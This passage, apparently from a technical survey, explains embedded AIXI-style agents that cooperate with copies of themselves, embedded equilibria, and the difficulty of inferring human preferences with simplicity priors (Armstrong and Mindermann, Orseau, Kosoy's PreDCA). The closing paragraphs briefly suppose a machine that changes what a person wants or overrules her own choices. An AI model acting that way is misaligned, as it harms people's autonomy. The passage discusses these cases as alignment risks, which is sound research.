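Row's move does not affect Column's in any of the four universes. The two moves are linked only in Row's beliefs, because Row does not know which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their actions determined which universe they live in. Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing about Column from its own moves.

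Meulemans and colleagues argue for using the evidential rule because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and suits current AI models, which estimate which events tend to follow others and cannot easily represent an intervention from outside.

### Functional similarity

Agents have *functional similarity* when one agent's policy carries information about the others. This can happen because they have a common origin, as with relatives who share genes or AI systems built on the same base model. It can also happen when unrelated agents face the same task and arrive at the same method.

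Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity between an agent's policy π and its environment ν, which contains the other agents, as

similarity = log [*w*(π, ν) / (*w*(π) × *w*(ν))]

where *w* is the agent's prior. The formula compares the probability of a universe with what it would be if the policy and the environment were independent. In the table, each player is equally likely to make either move, so independence would give every universe a probability of 0.25. With logarithms to base 2, the universes with matching moves score log(0.4/0.25) = 0.68 bits, and the others score −1.32 bits. If every universe scored zero, the agent would behave exactly like a decoupled one.

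Taking similarity into account also improves prediction on average. In a universe with a score of 0.68 bits, the upper bound on total prediction error is 0.68 bits lower for an agent that models itself and its environment jointly than for one that models them separately. The bound is higher in a universe with a negative score, but joint prediction is never worse when averaged over the prior.

A simplicity prior favours universes with similar agents because those universes have shorter descriptions. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two different agents of this size takes about 2,000, but a universe with two copies of the same agent takes only 1,000 plus a few more to specify the repetition. Each extra bit halves the prior probability. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universal prior always links policies and environments in this way, whatever the programming language,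 and that for any given limit, some pairs have a similarity above it.

A copy can still be unlikely in any particular meeting. Each other possible partner has a tiny probability, but there are so many that together they can far outweigh the copy. If describing the partner as "the same again" takes five bits, the prior probability of a copy is only about 3%, so an agent usually needs further evidence to expect one.

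### Discovering that the other player is a copy

In one of the paper's examples, two identical embedded agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing that they are identical. They care only about the current round, so neither cooperates to earn later rewards. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns an agent 1 more than cooperating against an independent player, but 1 less against a copy. As a result, each agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

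Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy of itself, and 1 − α to the other's policy being a random draw from a large class. Suppose α is 0.2, a tenth of the policies in the class always defect against a defector, and half of the remaining ones switch to cooperating after each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Share of policies that would have defected every time | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
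|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | cooperate |

Matching moves are evidence that the other player is a copy, because a copy was certain to make the same moves, while an independent player could have made them only by chance. The two agents are identical, so they switch to cooperation in the same round. That match is further evidence that they are copies, and they cooperate from then on.

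If α were below about 0.09, the two agents would defect forever. As long as both defect, neither can rule out that the other is a policy that always defects, so the probability each assigns to the other being its copy never reaches one half. In general, if a share *m* of the policies always defects, α has to be above *m*/(1 + *m*) for the agents to ever cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a simplicity prior would make α large enough for cooperation. This is doubtful, because "always defect" is also a very short program. If that program takes three bits, constant defectors make up at least an eighth of the class, and α has to be above 0.11 for cooperation. If "the same again" takes five bits, α is about 0.03, which is below that threshold, so two identical agents would defect forever.

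### Two kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, a player considering a different policy assumes that the others would keep theirs. That assumption rules out mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and it can be false for agents that run the same program. Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium that do not rely on this assumption.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its moves relate to the other players' moves. Nothing that actually happens contradicts these beliefs, but they may differ between players. In an *embedded equilibrium*, all players share one account of how their policies are related, and use it to work out what would happen if one of them deviated.

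Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if the players share an account in which they always choose the same action. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, under an account in which the players' policies are unrelated. Every embedded equilibrium is a subjective one, but the reverse is not true.

Players in a repeated game come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if they know their own payoffs, see every move, and have priors that meet two conditions. Each prior must have a grain of truth, which now means giving positive probability to the whole universe, including the player's own policy. It must also have a *grain of uncertainty*, which means giving positive probability to every possible history. Otherwise, a player could not calculate what would follow an action it never takes. To be sure of approaching an embedded equilibrium, the players also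 need to start with identical beliefs, as the two agents in the last example did.

If players have to learn their rewards or see only part of what happens, they reach only a weaker version of the subjective equilibrium, which allows for private information. Even an exact subjective equilibrium rules out little in these conditions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, each player might believe that departing from its policy would lead to disaster, as Ben did in "AIXI in a world that contains other AIXI agents".

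In such environments, a decoupled agent can also learn to cooperate with its copy, but only if it believes that its environment copies its moves, so that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. This belief is false, although it leads to the same predictions that an embedded agent makes.

### The Reflective Universal Inductor

Row's prior has a grain of truth only if it includes universes in which Column predicts Row the same way Row predicts Column. Reflective oracles make this possible for embedded agents, as they did for AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*.

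The inductor is a weighted mixture of the predictions of all programs that can consult an oracle. Given a history and a threshold *p*, the oracle answers whether the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. The mixture and the oracle's answers depend on each other, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that the two can be consistent.

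| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What programs can ask about | the output of any program | the mixture's next prediction |
| Programs that never finish | the oracle fills in the missing probabilities arbitrarily | the missing probabilities add nothing to the mixture |
| The agents' priors | may differ | must be the same |
| Queries before each output bit | unlimited | a limit that the program sets in advance |
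| Planning | unlimited horizon | a finite number of steps, calculated approximately |

The inductor is closer to the original universal prior, which also gives no weight to output that never arrives, but its agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. If they keep extending this horizon and reducing their errors, they still approach a subjective equilibrium. An agent with a fixed horizon may never learn to respond well to its own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues show that Self-AIXI can fail in the same way, which refutes the conjecture that it would fail only in exotic cases.

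The paper attributes *infinite-order theory of mind* to agents with a grain of truth. Formally, this is Blackwell and Dubins's result that forecasts converge to the true probabilities, applied to a universe that contains the agent and everyone who predicts it. Column's predictions about Row affect what Column does, so Row's forecasts can become accurate only if they account for those predictions, for Column's predictions about Row's predictions, and so on.

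Unlike a level-2 player in the tiger game, which works through its nested models one layer at a time, an agent with the inductor does not work through any, because the oracle's answers are already consistent at every level. "Infinite-order" therefore describes how accurate the agent's forecasts of behaviour become, and the agent can make these forecasts without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone.

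### Same algorithm, different goals

Earlier methods based cooperation on reading another agent's code, on a numerical similarity score, or on whether others share one's utility function, as the Bayesian Reciprocator does. Meulemans and colleagues say that joint prediction generalises all of these methods. Agents that share an algorithm but not a goal are a good test of that claim.

Suppose Ada and Bo run the same planner. Ada has the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, but Bo's goal may simply be to defect. Ada is certain that they share the planner and assigns probability *s* to their also sharing a goal. If they do, Bo will make the same move as Ada; otherwise he will defect.

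Cooperating is then worth 3*s* to Ada. Defecting is worth 1, because Bo will defect too in either case. She should therefore cooperate only if *s* is above 1/3. Knowing that they run the same algorithm is not enough for her to decide. If *s* is 0.1 and Ada assumes that agents with the same algorithm make the same moves, she will cooperate expecting a payoff of 3 and get 0.3 on average.

Ada can infer from the shared algorithm how Bo turns goals into actions, but not what his goals are. If she notices that she never plans more than two moves ahead, she should expect the same of him, even if his goal is different. To predict his moves in a new situation, she would have to run the planner with his goal, which means using an intentional model.

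The framework's hypotheses can include universes in which two agents use the same planner with different goals, because Meulemans and colleagues describe programs as templates with slots for subroutines. If the planner takes 500 bits to describe and each goal takes 20, this universe takes about 540 bits, compared with 1,040 if each agent has its own planner. A simplicity prior therefore assigns a higher probability to the universe with the shared planner.

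However, the paper's theorem about shared subroutines may not cover this case. The theorem requires that a program could recover everything a subroutine does by observing the complete agent, but observing an agent with one goal doesn't reveal what its planner would do with a different goal.

The framework does not have to represent the other agent's utility function. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to actions and observations, and divides the universe only into the agent's own policy and everything else. The two agents who discovered that they were copies compared the possibility that they shared a policy with the possibility that their policies were independent, and never considered what the other wanted. As with AIXI, the shortest programs may contain goals, but the agent does not identify them.

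The claim that joint prediction generalises the Reciprocator is therefore only partly right. Joint prediction can detect more kinds of similarity, including a shared utility function. But it does not calculate the probability that another agent has the same utility function, which the Reciprocator needs for every decision.

The two kinds of agent also cooperate for different reasons. Suppose Row sees Column cooperate before choosing its own move. If Row is a Reciprocator and is certain that Column is one too, it values both payoffs equally, so it cooperates for a total of 3 + 3 = 6 rather than defecting for 5 + 0 = 5. If Row is an embedded agent that cares only about its own payoff, it defects, because defecting gives it 5 and cooperating gives it 3. Its move can no longer be evidence about Column's, because it already knows what Column did.

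### Objections and replies

Defenders of causal decision theory object that evidential reasoners may choose an action because it is evidence of a good outcome, even when it does not cause that outcome. Suppose a gene makes people enjoy late walks and also gives them headaches, but walking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner might stay at home because walking would suggest that she has the gene, even though staying at home cannot remove it. A common reply is that her wish to walk is already evidence of the gene, so actually walking adds no more. An embedded agent could similarly learn about itself from its past actions, but early on it may have too few of them to avoid the mistake.

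Meulemans and colleagues accept that causal decision theory is correct for an agent outside the system it models. They argue that an embedded agent's choice is an event in the universe like any other, so treating it as an outside intervention discards evidence and can make predictions less accurate. The argument about accuracy is weaker in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because two copies of a causal reasoner can correctly predict that both will defect. The copies disagree with evidential reasoners only about what would have happened if one copy had cooperated.

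Experience may never settle that disagreement. Once two agents always cooperate, their history is consistent with both "the other would have defected if I had", which supports cooperation, and "the other would have cooperated anyway", which supports defection. Neither agent will see evidence that could distinguish these beliefs, so a subjective equilibrium can rest on a false one.

Embedded agents can also get stuck avoiding actions they wrongly expect to be harmful more easily than decoupled agents can, because they can treat their own choice of an unfamiliar action as evidence that they live in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to these agents, which would carry the method's usual risk that exploration causes permanent damage.

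The framework resembles *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything, and then sticks to it. Both allow copies to cooperate without communicating, but embedded agents update on what they observe. This matters if one copy moves before the other in the prisoner's dilemma. An embedded agent that moves second and sees cooperation will defect, because it gets 5 instead of 3. The first player foresees this and defects, so each gets 1. An updateless agent could commit to the policy "cooperate if I move first, and copy the other's move if I move second". Two such copies would get 3 each.

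Meulemans and colleagues leave out decision theories in which an agent chooses a whole policy, because these are hard to formalise for agents that act repeatedly. They also leave out *functional decision theory*, in which an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. A deterministic program cannot give a different output, and nobody has yet defined precisely what it would mean if it did. Embedded agents avoid this question because they are uncertain which program they are running.

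Like reflective AIXI, these agents cannot run exactly on any computer and must all share one oracle. A practical approximation would probably lack a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the benefit it would keep. They point out that a neural network trained on agents that predict each other can produce a forecast without simulating an endless chain of predictions. Weis and colleagues drew on the framework in a 2026 experiment in which neural networks learned to cooperate, but by extorting each other rather than by recognising copies.

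In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* credited the framework with addressing AIXI's inability to model itself or other AIXI agents. Marcus Hutter co-authored both works, so this assessment is not independent. *From AGI to ASI* also describes the gap between this kind of theory and practical deep learning as an open problem, and suggests that developers may build superintelligent AI before anyone closes it.

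## Inferring a utility function with a simplicity prior

AIXI and the embedded agents may predict another agent by running a program that contains its utility function, but they never identify that function. An engineer who wants a machine to serve someone's wishes has to identify that person's utility function. Universal agents learn by preferring short programs, so the engineer could similarly try choosing the simplest utility function that fits the person's behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that this fails unless the observer already assumes something about how the person turns wishes into actions.

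### Splitting a policy in two

Leah walks through a hedge maze with ten forks, turning left or right at each, and ends up at a fountain. She can't tell where she is from what she sees, so her policy is a list of ten turns, one of 1,024 possible lists. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who knows this policy perfectly can split it into a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function rates how good each action is in each situation. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of Leah's reasoning, including her mistakes and biases.

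In the sensible split, Leah wants to reach the fountain and is fairly good at finding her way. Three *degenerate* pairs fit her behaviour equally well:

- The planner ignores the reward function and always returns these ten turns. The reward is zero everywhere.
- Each turn she actually makes has a reward of 1, and every other turn 0. The planner picks the turn with the highest immediate reward.
- Each turn she makes has a reward of −1, and every other turn 0. The planner picks the turn with the lowest immediate reward.

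The sensible pair also has an opposite, in which Leah hates the fountain and is as good at acting against her own wishes as the real Leah is at fulfilling them.

All these pairs predict the same ten turns, so an observer who only wants to forecast Leah can use any of them. Their predictions would differ if she had a different goal. If the only reward were for reaching a certain bench, the sensible planner would work out a route to it. The planner that ignores rewards would repeat the old turns, and the one that looks only at immediate rewards would have no reason to prefer either direction until the bench was one step away.

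They also imply different actions for a helper. Under the second pair, the helper should assist Leah in repeating every turn, including any she made by mistake, while under the mirror image it should keep her away from the fountain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about a helper's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best it could have done. Whatever the helper does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret, and behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

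An observer who watches the man cross the bridge after his café has closed can tell whether he likes coffee or bridges, but only by assuming that he plans sensibly. Without that assumption, more observation does not help, because the observer in this problem already knows what the person would do in every situation.

### Why the wrong pairs are simple

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Their proof starts from any pair that fits the policy, such as the simplest one.

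1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. A program needs only a few extra bits to do this, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the pair.
2. A few more bits turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the first, the program wraps the policy in a function that ignores its input. For the second, it adds the rule "1 if the action is what the policy would do, otherwise 0" and an instruction to pick the highest value. For the third, it adds two minus signs.
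3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits, and so at most slightly more complex than the sensible one.

If the sensible pair takes 10,000 bits to describe and these steps take 50, no degenerate pair takes more than 10,050. The sensible pair's mirror image adds only the two minus signs. If they take three bits, a simplicity prior favours the sensible pair over its mirror image by 8 to 1, and no observation can change those odds because both pairs predict the same actions from Leah.

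The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these steps are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as a single symbol and makes every other pair enormously long, but they would have to already know which pair is sensible.

Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the planner that ignores rewards, since it runs as fast as the policy. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours a reward of zero, and penalising only complicated planners favours the planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still satisfy this requirement by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

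### Is the sensible pair simple too?

The proof shows that the wrong pairs are nearly as simple as possible. This would matter less if the right pair were even simpler, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, on informal grounds, that it is not. A sensible account of a person has to include the size of each of their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also have to classify this effect as a mistake, but not classify paying more for chocolate one enjoys as a mistake. People disagree about such classifications. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study of a puzzle about gambles disagreed about which choice was rational, with some changing their minds after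 hearing an argument.

These observations show that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the alternatives. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might well contain something like wishes and a planner. If the argument worked, it would also imply that simplicity is useless for finding laws of physics, which few people believe. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and this split also has degenerate versions, such as an empty beginning followed by a "law" that dictates every event.

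The comparison only partly supports the conjecture's critics. Physicists can test whether a law still holds when the starting conditions change, but nobody can give Leah a new reward function and observe how her planner acts on it. The result about the mirror image also does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its mirror image would be only a few bits more complex.

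### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently make such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants. Assuming that everyone chooses perfectly would rule out the mirror-image explanation, in which a person wants the opposite and always chooses badly, but it would also imply that people wanted every one of their failures.

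In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice may call because she wants his money and expects to win, given the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her call is therefore explained equally by two reward functions that are exact opposites.

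Examining Alice's algorithm could settle the matter. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. But the observer has to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and nothing in a human brain is labelled. Watching Alice play when she knew Bob's hand would also help, if the observer assumed she was acting on that knowledge.

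### Goal-seeker or device?

An observer might check whether it makes sense to attribute goals to a system before trying to infer them. Orseau and colleagues do this by calculating the probability that the system is an *agent*, which acts to achieve a goal, rather than a *device*, which follows an input-output rule. They assign the two equal prior probabilities.

They tested the comparison on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move from its last move and what was in front of it. An agent tried to reach one of the balloons and took a best step with some unknown probability, so it could make mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability. A lower value means a more probable path, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

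| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The indirect route to the blue balloon favours it even more strongly, because a simple rule can fail at many points along such a long path. The fifth path is classified as an agent's only if the observer allows the goal to change. Otherwise, the agent description's score rises to 92.1, which is worse than the device description's.

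The method gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, but this figure is misleading. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, better than either description. The method only compares these two descriptions, so it cannot reject both.

Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem of degenerate pairs by fixing the planner and allowing only four goals. These restrictions are, in effect, normative assumptions. If the observer allowed every computable reward function, "move as this rule dictates" would also be a goal, and the wall-follower would count as an agent with almost no added complexity. Under a universal prior, devices can imitate agents with just as little added complexity, as noted in the defence of AIXI's implicit utilities.

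Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time, so that a device that contains a hidden planner would be heavily penalised. Agents would then have an unfair advantage, because their planning is not penalised, and everything might look like an agent. To compensate, the observer could double the penalty for the length of the goal. The weight of a 6-bit goal would drop from 1/64 to 1/4,096, and the weight of a goal that spells out 500 bits of behaviour would drop from 2^(−500) to 2^(−1000).

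### How rarely luck would do as well

A goal that merely restates behaviour is cheap compared with the behaviour, but expensive compared with a real goal. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal relies on this difference. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define an agent's intelligence relative to a goal by how rarely a random policy would do as well. They state the definition in terms of a loss, which the agent wants to be low. In terms of a utility function *U*, it is

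*g* = −log₂ Pr(a random policy scores at least as high on *U* as the agent's own policy)

If one random policy in 1,024 would do as well, *g* is 10. Kosoy's alignment protocol, PreDCA, combines this with a penalty for complexity. If *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for *U*, the weight of *U* is

2^(−*K*(*U*)) / Pr(a random policy scores at least as high) = 2^(*g* − *K*(*U*))

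A utility function gets a high weight if it is simple and the agent's policy scores unusually well on it. Suppose "reach the fountain" takes 6 bits to describe, only Leah's route leads there, and a random policy chooses each turn by flipping a coin.

| Utility function | Bits | Random policies that do at least as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the fountain | 6 | 1 in 1,024 | 16 |
| Make exactly these ten turns | about 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 |
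| Indifferent to everything | 1 | all | 0.5 |
| Avoid the fountain | 7 | all | 0.008 |
| Avoid each of these ten turns | about 11 | all | 0.0005 |

If these were the only candidates, the probability that Leah wanted to reach the fountain would be 0.91. Her behaviour fits the second candidate perfectly, but describing it takes as many bits as the fit gains. In a maze with 20 forks and only one route to the fountain, the first candidate's weight would rise to 16,384, while the second's would stay at about 1.

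Kosoy's weight for the mirror image is 2,048 times smaller than for the sensible pair, although Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the mirror image is almost as simple. This does not contradict their theorem, because Kosoy's weight does not allow for an arbitrary planner. It is based on the assumption that an agent tends to get what it wants, so a Leah who is highly skilled at defeating her own wishes is very improbable, however short her description. This assumption is also normative, though much weaker than perfect rationality.

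### Choosing the random policies

The result depends on what counts as random behaviour. Suppose a toy car turns left at all 100 forks of a larger maze. Coin flips would produce the same turns with probability 2^-100, while "turn left every time" might take only 5 bits to describe. That rule would get a weight of 2^95, so the measure would attribute a very strong preference for left turns to the car even if it turned left only because its axle was bent. The same could happen with a person. With coin flips as the baseline, "act exactly as this brain would" would get an enormous weight if the person made many more left-or-right choices in a lifetime than the number of bits needed to describe their brain.

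Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior instead. "Always turn left" then comes up about once in 2^5 draws, and the weight of the matching utility function falls to about 1. If Leah's ten turns follow no pattern, describing them still takes about 10 bits, so her table stays much the same.

A simplicity prior also limits the weight a utility function *U* can gain, because "find the best route for *U*" is itself a short description of a policy. If the planner and the map take *k* bits, that policy comes up at least once in about 2^(*K*(*U*) + *k*) draws, so the weight of *U* can never exceed about 2^*k*, however long the observer watches. A 500-bit planner leaves plenty of room for the weight to grow, but with a very short one, the observer could hardly use the measure to distinguish a goal from a habit. Kosoy has also proposed penalising policies for computing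 time, so that searching for a route is penalised more than checking whether someone has arrived.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning that allows for imperfect choices. Its measure can test behaviour against one known utility function, a class of them, or a set of variables. An observer could use the last option to measure how strongly a thermostat controls the temperature without knowing its setting. The observer still has to choose which utility functions or variables to consider.

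### Mistakes and false beliefs

Suppose Leah wants to reach the fountain but always confuses left and right at the seventh fork, and ends up at a bench. If only her route leads to the bench and "reach the bench" also takes 6 bits, it gets a weight of 16. "Reach the fountain" gets 1/64, because every other policy does at least as well as hers. Another utility function could reward ending up near the fountain. If 32 of the 1,024 routes end at least as near as hers, its weight is 0.5, still far below 16. The measure allows for a planner that falls slightly short of the best, but it treats a reliable mistake as a preference for the result. Armstrong and Mindermann worried most about such cases, since human biases are often systematic.

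Leah might instead have a mistaken map that shows the fountain where the bench is. The formula for *g* takes the agent's beliefs as given, so an observer who supplies the true map will again conclude that she wanted the bench. To infer her beliefs as well, the observer has to search over pairs of maps and utility functions. If the mistaken map takes 5 extra bits to describe, "wants the fountain and has this map" gets a weight of 2^(10 − 6 − 5) = 0.5. It could overtake "wants the bench" only with further evidence, such as Leah turning round as soon as she sees the bench. The food-truck example has the same ambiguity, but here the prior penalises each explanation by its length in bits.

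### Finding the agent's program

The measure compares Leah's policy with policies she did not follow, so the observer has to know what would have happened under each of them. This is easy in a maze, but in the wider world the observer first has to find the agent, which Kosoy and Appel treat as a question about which programs the universe is running.

The theory uses *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a belief can be a set of probability distributions and the agent prepares for the worst of them. A hypothesis covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a lamp is green with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0, and the observer has no idea what the output is. The probability that the universe isn't running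 the program is then at most 1 − (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.4. Asking whether the universe is running a program only makes sense if the observer is uncertain about its output, which is one reason the theory needs more than ordinary probabilities.

PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", uses these tools to decide whom an AI should serve. The AI looks for *precursors*, agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently, such as the engineer who switched it on. Many programs could have produced the engineer's actions, so the AI chooses the one with the highest value of *g* − *K*(*U*). It then discards precursors that are not human and acts on the utility functions of the rest. The protocol is an informal outline, and nobody can compute its quantities exactly, because no program can find the shortest description in every case.

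The theory also restricts what an agent can want. Its *monotonicity principle* is that running more programs can never make things worse. If an agent's only possible experiences are of a red room and a green room, having neither must be the worst outcome for it and having both must be the best. A world full of suffering could then never be worse than no world at all, although many people think it could. Kosoy has called this the strongest objection to the theory. One possible answer is that people don't think about themselves the way the theory describes, but then a protocol based on the theory might assign them utility functions they don't have.

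PreDCA uses only what people wanted before the AI existed. This deals with a danger that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which a machine that is unsure what someone wants changes the person to want something easier to provide. But the machine could still overrule people. Suppose Leah's own choices would score 60 on her true utility function, and a machine's choices for her could score 100. A machine that maximised this function would make her choices for her, unless the function gave enough weight to her choosing for herself.
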